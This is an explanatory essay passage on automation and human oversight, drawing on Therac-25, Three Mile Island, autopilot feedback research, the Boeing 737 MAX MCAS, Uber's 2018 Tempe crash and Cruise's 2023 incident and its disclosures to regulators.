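A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock to check the current from the machine's electron gun. This interlock guarded against a fault much closer to the one at Tyler. AECL called it redundant, but the users disagreed.

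In February 1987, after the last accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. AECL's final plan that July included the turntable device, a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse, and clearer error messages. The old software had shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit worked independently of the software but still took its signal from the ion chambers. Because it was designed to detect a high pulse rather than measure the total dose, it did not need an accurate reading far above the chambers' normal range.

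### Two kinds of wrong signal

The relief-valve lamp was wired so that it did not measure the valve and could not detect a jam. Anyone who read the wiring diagram could have worked this out before the accident. The dose display showed a real measurement, which was good enough for ordinary treatments. Staff at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in the two years before the first accident there, so they had good reason to trust the display within its normal range. Those treatments gave them no information about how it would behave outside that range.

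The two systems therefore needed different repairs. The lamp at Three Mile Island needed a position sensor. The Therac-25 already had a sensor in the beam, and a second one with the same range could have saturated too, so the machine needed a sensor that worked at the highest dose it could deliver, or at least a warning that the reading had gone out of range.

The two accidents also differ in how much time the operators had to respond. The crew at Three Mile Island had well over an hour in which a correct lamp could have helped them save the core. At Tyler the first burst was over before anybody could have read a display, so only an automatic interlock could have prevented it. With a correct reading, though, the operator would not have fired again, and the hospital would not have used the faulty machine on a second patient three weeks later.

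### Whether the operators were to blame

Other investigations of Three Mile Island concluded that the fundamental cause was operator error, since the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps on. The President's Commission agreed about the pumps and called inappropriate operator action the major factor in making the accident serious, but it did not think this explained why the operators had acted as they did. It pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, warnings from earlier accidents that had never reached the crew, and a control room unsuited to emergencies. Given these problems, it considered such an accident "eventually inevitable".

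Davis-Besse supports the Commission's view, because a different crew at another plant had also cut back the emergency water when the pressurizer filled. It also partly supports the critics, because that crew found the leak in about 20 minutes. Better training could probably have prevented the damage at Three Mile Island, where correct readings of the pressure, the temperature and the water in the sump were all available. The Commission wanted better training, but it also thought a few inexpensive changes to the control room would have helped considerably.

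The case against the operator at Tyler is much weaker. She made a typing error, corrected it as the machine allowed, and pressed a key that operators used routinely. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The manual did not explain the error codes, and her instructors had told her the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. More training from them would have made her trust the machine more.

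Leveson and Turner reject "human error" as an explanation because it could describe almost any cause of an accident, including a designer's decision to leave out a backup. They are nearly as critical of blaming a single software error, since complex software will always contain another. They argue that operators cannot be responsible for checking that software works correctly unless they have some way to detect its errors.

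Hospital physicists could have done some of this checking, and many already tested a new machine's interlocks before using it. Leveson and Turner quote a report by J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute, who thought few physicists had the time or resources to assess a machine's safety fully. Rawlinson suggested that an independent panel analyse each new type of accelerator before any hospital in its area used it.

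## Autopilots that act without telling the crew

The lamp at Three Mile Island and the dose display on the Therac-25 gave false readings, but an autopilot can leave a crew just as badly informed even when every cockpit instrument is correct. If an engine on one side slowly loses power, the autopilot corrects the resulting turn. The flight stays smooth, so the crew may not notice anything until the autopilot can no longer compensate.

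Norman's 1989 paper, published as a book chapter in 1990, is largely about cases like this, which he blamed on missing feedback. If Bainbridge was right to doubt that people can effectively monitor a reliable machine, better feedback might only partly solve the problem.

### Norman's argument and his three cases

The argument has six steps:

1. People who control a system by hand see the result of each action, so they stay informed about its condition.
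2. Automation does this work well in normal conditions but can't handle every abnormality, so a person still has to be ready to step in.
3. To step in well, that person needs continual information about what is happening.
4. Autopilots correct problems without drawing attention to them.
5. Crews can lose track of a flight when no automation is involved, and they can keep track while somebody else flies, provided that the person flying talks to them.
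6. The fault therefore lies in the missing feedback.

Without the claim about human crews, the accidents would fit just as well with the view that automation itself is the problem. Norman therefore chose two cases with an autopilot and one without.

In February 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power over the Pacific. According to Norman, the autopilot kept the aircraft steady until it could no longer compensate, which left the crew too little time to find the cause. The 747 rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, and it was severely damaged.

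The second case comes from a report that a captain sent to NASA in 1987. The second officer noticed that the fuel in tank 3 was falling, although all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right, and told the first officer to switch off the autopilot to check. The aircraft began to roll. The autopilot had been compensating for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds while fuel streamed off the wing.

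The third case, a commuter flight that crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979, did not involve an autopilot. The first officer said the approach was too low, but the captain, who may already have been dead from a heart attack, did not answer. The captain was also president of the airline, had just hired the first officer, often flew low and hardly ever answered anyone, so his silence was almost no evidence that he was ill. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated, accepted this but thought the steep path, fast descent and high airspeed should have worried the first officer.

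United Airlines had already tested such situations in a simulator by having captains feign a subtle collapse during the approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. More recently, *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* proposed a system that detects a change in the pilot's condition and alerts the pilot, air traffic controllers and cabin crew. The proposal is still exploratory.

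### A first officer who talks

Norman then asks the reader to imagine one captain who hands control to an autopilot and another who hands it to a first officer. Neither captain is flying any more, but a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain would then start looking for the cause, perhaps long before the aircraft was in danger.

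This is a plausible guess about what a good first officer would do, and Norman planned to test it in a real experiment. But a first officer who stayed as silent as the captain on Cape Cod would be no better than the autopilot at alerting the crew.

Norman also concedes that the information was available in all three cases. Autopilots move the same controls that pilots use, so the wheel had visibly turned in both aircraft, but nobody remarked on it in time. When Norman took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report on the original incident.

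The turned wheel was accurate and in plain view but still failed to inform the crew, so feedback must also bring a change to their attention. This is easy for faults that designers have foreseen. Norman thought any competent computer scientist could write a program to notice that an autopilot was correcting more than usual. Nobody then knew how to do the same for unforeseen faults, or how to make a machine mention them as naturally as a colleague would. He thought designers often left out feedback because the automation works perfectly well without it. When he later put the essay online as *Problem of Automation*, he said it was still relevant, especially as automation was moving into cars.

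### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge had described the same hazard in process plants. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so that operators don't see the trend until it is out of control. She recommended that automatic systems watch for unusual changes in the variables they control, and that they fail obviously.

Her other objections concern what automation does to the operator. Manual skill fades without use, particularly the sense of how much to correct and when. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. After years of monitoring, they may correct too strongly and set the process swinging back and forth. It is then hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from the operator's corrections.

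Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, managers had to stay through the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

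Making the machine more reliable does not remove these difficulties, because operators then get less practice and have less reason to watch it. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might therefore need the most operator training. A designer cannot keep operators alert by making the machine fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Bainbridge also mentioned an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

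### Where they disagree

Norman and Bainbridge would both have welcomed an alert that the 747's autopilot was correcting more and more. They would have disagreed about how well prepared the crew was to take over after hours of watching the autopilot fly.

*Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop, in which a person acts on the system, from an information loop, in which the person is kept informed. Norman wanted to bring crews back into the information loop. Bainbridge doubted that this would be enough, because automation leaves the operator a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

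Norman and Bainbridge also draw opposite lessons about better automation. Norman thought the machines of the 1980s were at an awkward middle level because they could take over the flying but couldn't discuss it. He wanted them to become either simpler or more intelligent. Bainbridge thought a more capable machine was harder to supervise, because the person has less to do and can follow fewer of its decisions. If Norman is right, people who get good feedback should take over about equally well from simple and highly automated systems, but if Bainbridge is right, they should do worse as the machine does more.

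### What happens when the automation fails

An early experiment supported Bainbridge's view. Wickens and Kessel found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one (cited in Strauch, 2017, a tribute to Bainbridge's paper).

Later researchers compared different degrees of automation. A system can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out, and its degree of automation rises as it does more of these and leaves less of each to the person. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that with more automation, people did better and had less work while the system worked, but knew less about what was going on and did worse when it failed. The group calls this the lumberjack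 effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

The meta-analysis measured these trends with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task themselves. The second correlation reached −0.90 in comparisons between automation that only informed people and automation that also chose actions for them. This suggests that it is sensible to keep a person involved in choosing actions, but the figure comes from only two experiments. Because the analysis used ranks, it shows the direction of the effect much better than its size.

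*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the computer highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the others, the computer resolved such conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both systems missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated system did not catch significantly fewer of these, but they took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones they caught.

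The more automated system recorded every altitude change in an event log on the student's screen. But the log could show only what the computer had done, so a missed conflict left no entry. Norman's remedy suits a fault that the automation is already correcting, such as the 747's loss of power, because the machine can report the correction. When the machine has missed the problem, the person still has to find it by watching, and Bainbridge's objection applies in full. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that programmers who review the work of AI agents similarly lose touch with the code and struggle to fix even simple faults.

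However, students are not professional operators, and the meta-analysis also included few experts in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex plants differ in kind from simple laboratory tasks, so results from one may not apply to the other. Their later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), examined an experiment with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. It reported that the crews were more aware of the situation with more automation, and did not handle failures measurably worse.

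Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for several reasons:

- The automation helped crews work through test procedures, and it did not itself fail. The fault was in the simulated plant, where a valve did not close.
- The questionnaire on awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings were.
- Only eight crews took part in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference.
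- The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

The point about the questionnaire is the most damaging, because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, as was roughly the case at Three Mile Island. The point about the valve fairly defends the lumberjack effect, but it matters less to a plant's owner, who needs crews to catch stuck valves as well as faulty software. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for real work settings. The evidence that people recover more slowly when a more automated system fails is therefore good for simplified tasks but still thin for experts.

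### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The accidents killed all 346 people on board, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'*. On both aircraft, which were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off. The pilots were flying by hand and fighting to keep the aircraft in the air, so boredom and poor vigilance do not explain the crashes.

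The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which improves handling at certain speeds and angles. When the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

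Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On both accident flights, that sensor read far too high. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds at a time. The pilots could raise the nose again with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS started again from the new position five seconds after they released it. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. The FAA's (2020) review of the repaired aircraft lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

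### What the pilots knew

Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. They could see and hear some of its effects, because two large wheels beside the pilots' knees turn whenever the stabiliser moves, much as the control wheel turned in Norman's cases. But the wheels also turn in normal flight, when the speed trim system adjusts the stabiliser, so a pilot could not tell from their movement which program was responsible or why.

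The evening before the accident, another crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric power to the stabiliser, turned the trim wheels by hand and completed the flight. Their captain, who had never heard of MCAS, reasonably reported that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction. The maintenance log recorded the disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but not the stall warning that had continued for most of the flight or the crew's switching off of the stabiliser power, so the next crew took off without the most useful evidence about their aircraft.

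Comparing the two sensors could have exposed the false reading. Boeing had intended every MAX to display the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the sensors' readings differed, but because of a software error, the message worked only on planes with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Neither airline had bought the gauge, so the message could not appear. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update.

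The Lion Air pilots would have learned from the message that a sensor was wrong, but not that a program was using it to move the tail. They might still have failed to connect the two in the few minutes they had. The message would probably have been more useful on the ground after the previous flight, when it would have pointed engineers to the faulty sensor in time to replace it.

The Ethiopian crew had more information, because Boeing and the FAA had told airlines after the first accident how to recognise and stop the stabiliser movement. The pilots cut off electric power to the stabiliser, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheels by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Better feedback would have helped the Lion Air crew, but the Ethiopian accident shows that it would not have made the original design safe.

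### What Boeing had assumed, and what it changed

In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. In simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser without simulating the failed sensor that would cause the movement, so the test pilots had only one problem to deal with. On the accident flights, the sensor's false reading also set off a stall warning, which shook the control column, and messages that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. An NTSB official quoted in Air101 (2019) said that Boeing had not evaluated the "actual scenario" of the two accidents.

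NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), one was that Boeing should reconsider its safety assessments, considering all the alerts pilots might face, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as it had assumed.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The new software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. It lets MCAS act only once each time the angle rises too high, and limits the movement so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists this software among four required design changes, along with display software that produces the missing disagreement message. Airlines also had to train pilots on MCAS, including in a flight simulator, according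 to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020).

The message and the training give pilots a better chance of understanding a failure. The changes to MCAS are more important because they prevent one bad sensor from setting it off, without a pilot having to diagnose anything. That is much safer than relying on even a perfectly informed crew to counter a dangerous program in a few minutes near the ground.

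### Too many alarms

The MAX pilots had too little information about MCAS and were overloaded with other warnings. Adding alerts can therefore make an emergency worse. Bainbridge wrote that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators, and Norman complained that each instrument had its own alarm with a single threshold, set without regard to the other instruments.

Even good alarms become a nuisance in large numbers. Suppose a control room has 200, and each gives a false signal in only one hour out of 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

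1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

in any hour, and about 80% over an eight-hour shift. Raising the thresholds reduces the false alarms but delays the true ones. In a real emergency, alarms are not independent either. One false sensor on the MAX set off several warnings, which looked to the pilots like several separate faults.

One answer is to rank the alerts. The NTSB wanted cockpits to show pilots more clearly what to do first when several alerts appear together. A 2020 US law required this for newly certified airliners, with a deadline at the end of 2022. When two further versions of the MAX missed the deadline, Congress exempted them but required Boeing to add another check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and speed warnings.

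The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already dealt with one such warning. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) gives the results of the agency's own review of the design. EASA allowed crews to disable the device that shakes the control column once they had established that the stall warning was false. This removes a distraction, but it relies on the crew's check, because a crew that misjudges the situation could switch off a true warning.

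Another approach, which designers call transparency, is to continuously show what the automation is doing, so that people need fewer alarms. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) defines transparency as making the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects directly observable. This is close to what Norman wanted from his talkative first officer. In slides for NASA, Wickens suggests that transparency might be a "free lunch", improving people's response to failures without losing the benefits of automation.

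The evidence so far is weaker than that. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. One reason may be that people differ in how well they can use the extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that more transparency led to more accurate use of automation only among people with better control of their attention. Norman warned in 1989 that a machine that reported too much would become a nagging "back-seat driver".

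## Self-driving cars, their human supervisors and their regulators

Airline pilots supervise automation with a trained colleague beside them. Companies that test self-driving cars have sometimes relied on one person behind the wheel, and driverless taxi services have moved the supervisor to an office that may be in another country. Regulators oversee these companies but learn what a car did mostly from the company that runs it. The person in the car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was not watching the road. After an incident in San Francisco in 2023, the company did not tell regulators about the most serious part of what its car had done.

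### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself along a test route for 19 minutes. The only person in it was an operator whose job was to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

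NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | It continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | No change |
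| 3.9 | Vehicle, following the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, following the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | A one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | An alert sounded and the software planned to slow down gradually |
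| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving sideways. It then treated her as stationary or, when it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, predicted that she would continue along her lane. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

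Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. It did so only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act. If the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake that hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

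The delay probably made less difference than the repeated reclassification. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had begun its hardest permitted braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. To avoid her altogether, the software would have had to predict her path in the four seconds before the 1.2-second mark.

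Volvo's own emergency braking, which did not depend on Uber's software, might have prevented the accident. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with its system on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British laboratory got similar results on a test track with a dummy.

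### The operator and her employer

A tablet showed the operator the route and the car's movement, but not that the software kept changing its classification of something ahead. Seeing those changes could have warned an attentive person that the software was having trouble identifying it.

The operator told investigators that she had been using this tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed no input from her, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. A camera inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it.

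The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

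Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's supervisors could also review video of the operators, but they rarely did. Uber knew that operators were breaking its phone rule, because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash.

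Uber later put a second person back in the car. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### The moral crumple zone

In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to people who are wrongly blamed for accidents involving an automated system over which they had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, in its announcement of a talk by Elish. The blame can be misplaced intentionally or unintentionally. A newspaper column reproduced in Memex's *Moral crumple zones* gives the Three Mile Island operators and Uber's safety driver as examples.

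In 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

There is a strong case for holding her responsible. She had a clear view of the road and could have taken control at any moment by braking or turning the wheel. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and her training had included pedestrians stepping into the road. Long monitoring is difficult because people can't help their minds wandering after half an hour, but she chose to play a television programme, and it was playing before the car reached a public road.

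The NTSB nevertheless called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system because it rarely fails. She may have learned from months of uneventful drives that she could look away safely. Uber had made her the last safeguard, removed the colleague who might have told her to put the phone away, and seldom used its camera to check on her.

The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the case only in part. The operator had real control and deserved some of the blame. But prosecutors charged only her, although Uber's managers had decided how much to rely on one person's attention. Her conviction may deter other operators from watching television, but it would not help when an operator is looking at the road and has stopped concentrating. A second operator or Volvo's automatic brakes might still protect a pedestrian in that case.

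### San Francisco, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her too, and the Nissan's driver fled. In a statement quoted by TipRanks, Cruise said its car had classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one. The car therefore pulled forward and dragged the woman about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

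Pulling over after a minor scrape clears the road for other traffic, but the software had not detected the person under the car. Cruise's cars were programmed to keep looking for a safe place to stop for up to 100 feet or a full block. This one stopped sooner because it detected interference with a tyre.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, follows the evidence through the night:

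- Within seconds, the car sent a computerised recording of its path to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. According to an interviewer's notes, one worker there saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over.
- Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video, which ended before the dragging.
- At 2:14 a.m., the full video was ready, with 45 seconds of footage from nine cameras. Cruise's system did not notify any employee until 6:28.
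- By 2:23 a.m., a contractor's photographs of the scene were in Cruise's database, including some that showed a trail of blood.
- At 3:45 a.m., a manager who had studied the remote assistance data told colleagues in an online channel that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath. The channel had 77 members.
- At meetings from 6 a.m., more than 100 employees, and then the senior leadership, discussed the dragging.

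Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting early news reports that had wrongly blamed the Cruise car, rather than the Nissan, for hitting the woman first. After they learned that the car had dragged her, they decided not to change the company's public statement. Its press staff continued to tell reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", and to show them a video that left out the dragging.

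### What Cruise told regulators

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, met Cruise on the morning after the accident. Before the meeting, it asked whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that a pedestrian was trapped underneath. Cruise called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" in notes from its own preparatory meeting.

Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to NHTSA at the meeting. Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions, but when an employee tried to play the full video from home, the picture kept freezing or going blank because of a poor internet connection. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some of those who briefed officials that day learned of the dragging only while watching the video with the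 officials.

NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw it without interruption and, according to Cruise's employees, discussed the dragging with them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permit, complained that Cruise had shown it only part of the accident and that another agency had told it about the dragging. Investigators could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had played for the DMV.

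The public found out on 6 October, when *Forbes* published a claim by the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors that the car had dragged the woman. A *Forbes* reporter had asked Cruise about the claim the day before, but Cruise did not respond. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October.

Outsiders could have worked out some of this. As a Cruise engineer noted, anyone could compare the point of impact in a Cruise video with bystanders' footage of where the car had ended up. But only Cruise had the complete recording. The police could have impounded the car on the night of the accident, but they let Cruise take it in return for a copy of the 14-second video.

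### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead them. Cruise repeated this finding about its spoken briefings when it released the report. The lawyers had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, so their account of what happened inside Cruise is detailed. But they worked for Cruise and GM, and they did not interview the regulators. Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also noted that the report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions (Smith, 2024).

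A bad connection can't excuse Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, which left out the dragging. Smith found that Cruise did mention it in a report due 30 days after the crash. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission.

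The affair hurt the business far more than these penalties did. Cruise took its cars off the road across the United States, and GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024). GM stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024. Because Cruise had no operator in the car to blame, the blame fell on the company and its managers.

### Remote staff

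Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026), a Norwegian news article, describes today's self-driving cars as a kind of remote-controlled taxi. Drivers sit in distant control rooms, sometimes in other countries, and oversee many cars at a time using steering wheels or buttons.

A remote driver steers the car, while a remote assistant gives advice and leaves the driving to the software. Waymo, which runs the best-known American service, described its remote staff as assistants in 2024. When a car meets something its software can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a person, who sees live camera images and a map of the car's surroundings. The person can answer or suggest a path, but the software may reject the suggestion.

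Tesla's remote staff appear to have more direct control. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July that Tesla had told NHTSA of a crash formally classified as a remote operator collision. After such a crash, investigators need to know what the car did, what the remote driver saw and how late the pictures arrived.

Neither kind of worker could probably have stopped the Cruise car in time. Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in less than five seconds, and in that time a worker would have had to receive the images, understand them and respond. Remote assistance works best when a car stops safely and signals for help, but a car may not send a signal if its software misinterprets a situation and detects no uncertainty.

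A person in the driver's seat can act faster, but does not always prevent a crash. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating the self-driving company Avride after 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes without yielding to other cars. The crash count excludes any crashes the monitors prevented, so it doesn't prove that the monitors were useless.

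Some future taxis will have no conventional controls for a monitor to use. Federal regulators are clearing the way for taxis without steering wheels, and perhaps later without brake pedals, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

### What the crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and the companies write the accounts themselves. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026. A car hit a stationary Waymo taxi from behind at a red light in Atlanta, and a passenger in the taxi reported a moderate injury. The public version gives the time of the crash, but the date and the streets are redacted. Without them, a reader would struggle to match the account with a police report or find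 a witness, though there is no reason to doubt it.

A bigger gap is that companies do not have to report how far their cars drive. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a study of reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers tried to count only crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. They found 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise and 20 involving other companies, but only Waymo had published its mileage.

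Waymo's cars had 64 crashes without a human driver over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which must therefore have been about 4 per million. Compared with that human rate, Cruise's 50 crashes would be a good record over 20 million miles, at 2.5 per million, but a poor one over 5 million, at 10 per million. The crash reports alone are not enough to tell whether Cruise's record was good or poor.

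The researchers also had to read the descriptions and judge which crashes were serious enough to count. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation on. Without this step, the comparison would have been unfair to Waymo, because companies report minor bumps that most drivers would not. But *Rise of the machines*, their study, calls this method "unsustainable" as the number of driverless cars grows.

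Waymo's own research, based on more than 220 million miles, found 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than among human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports this alongside the institute's finding of 81% fewer crashes with any injury. The two figures don't conflict, because they count different kinds of crashes. Together they are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but they don't cover companies that keep their mileage secret.

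Driver assistance, which still requires a person to watch the road, has prompted a similar dispute. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal filings listed one of Tesla's two systems as switched on in three more deaths. They questioned how much the public could learn from such heavily redacted records. A report that a system was on does not establish that it caused the crash, and the redacted details are often what a reader would need to judge whether it did.

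The US government is developing safety requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Regulators will still need evidence to tell whether cars meet them. Requiring companies to report their mileage would let regulators compare crash rates. If companies also had to hand over the complete recording after every serious injury, a regulator in the DMV's position would not have to depend on a company to select the right video, or on a video call to show it.

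## AI agents that report on their own work

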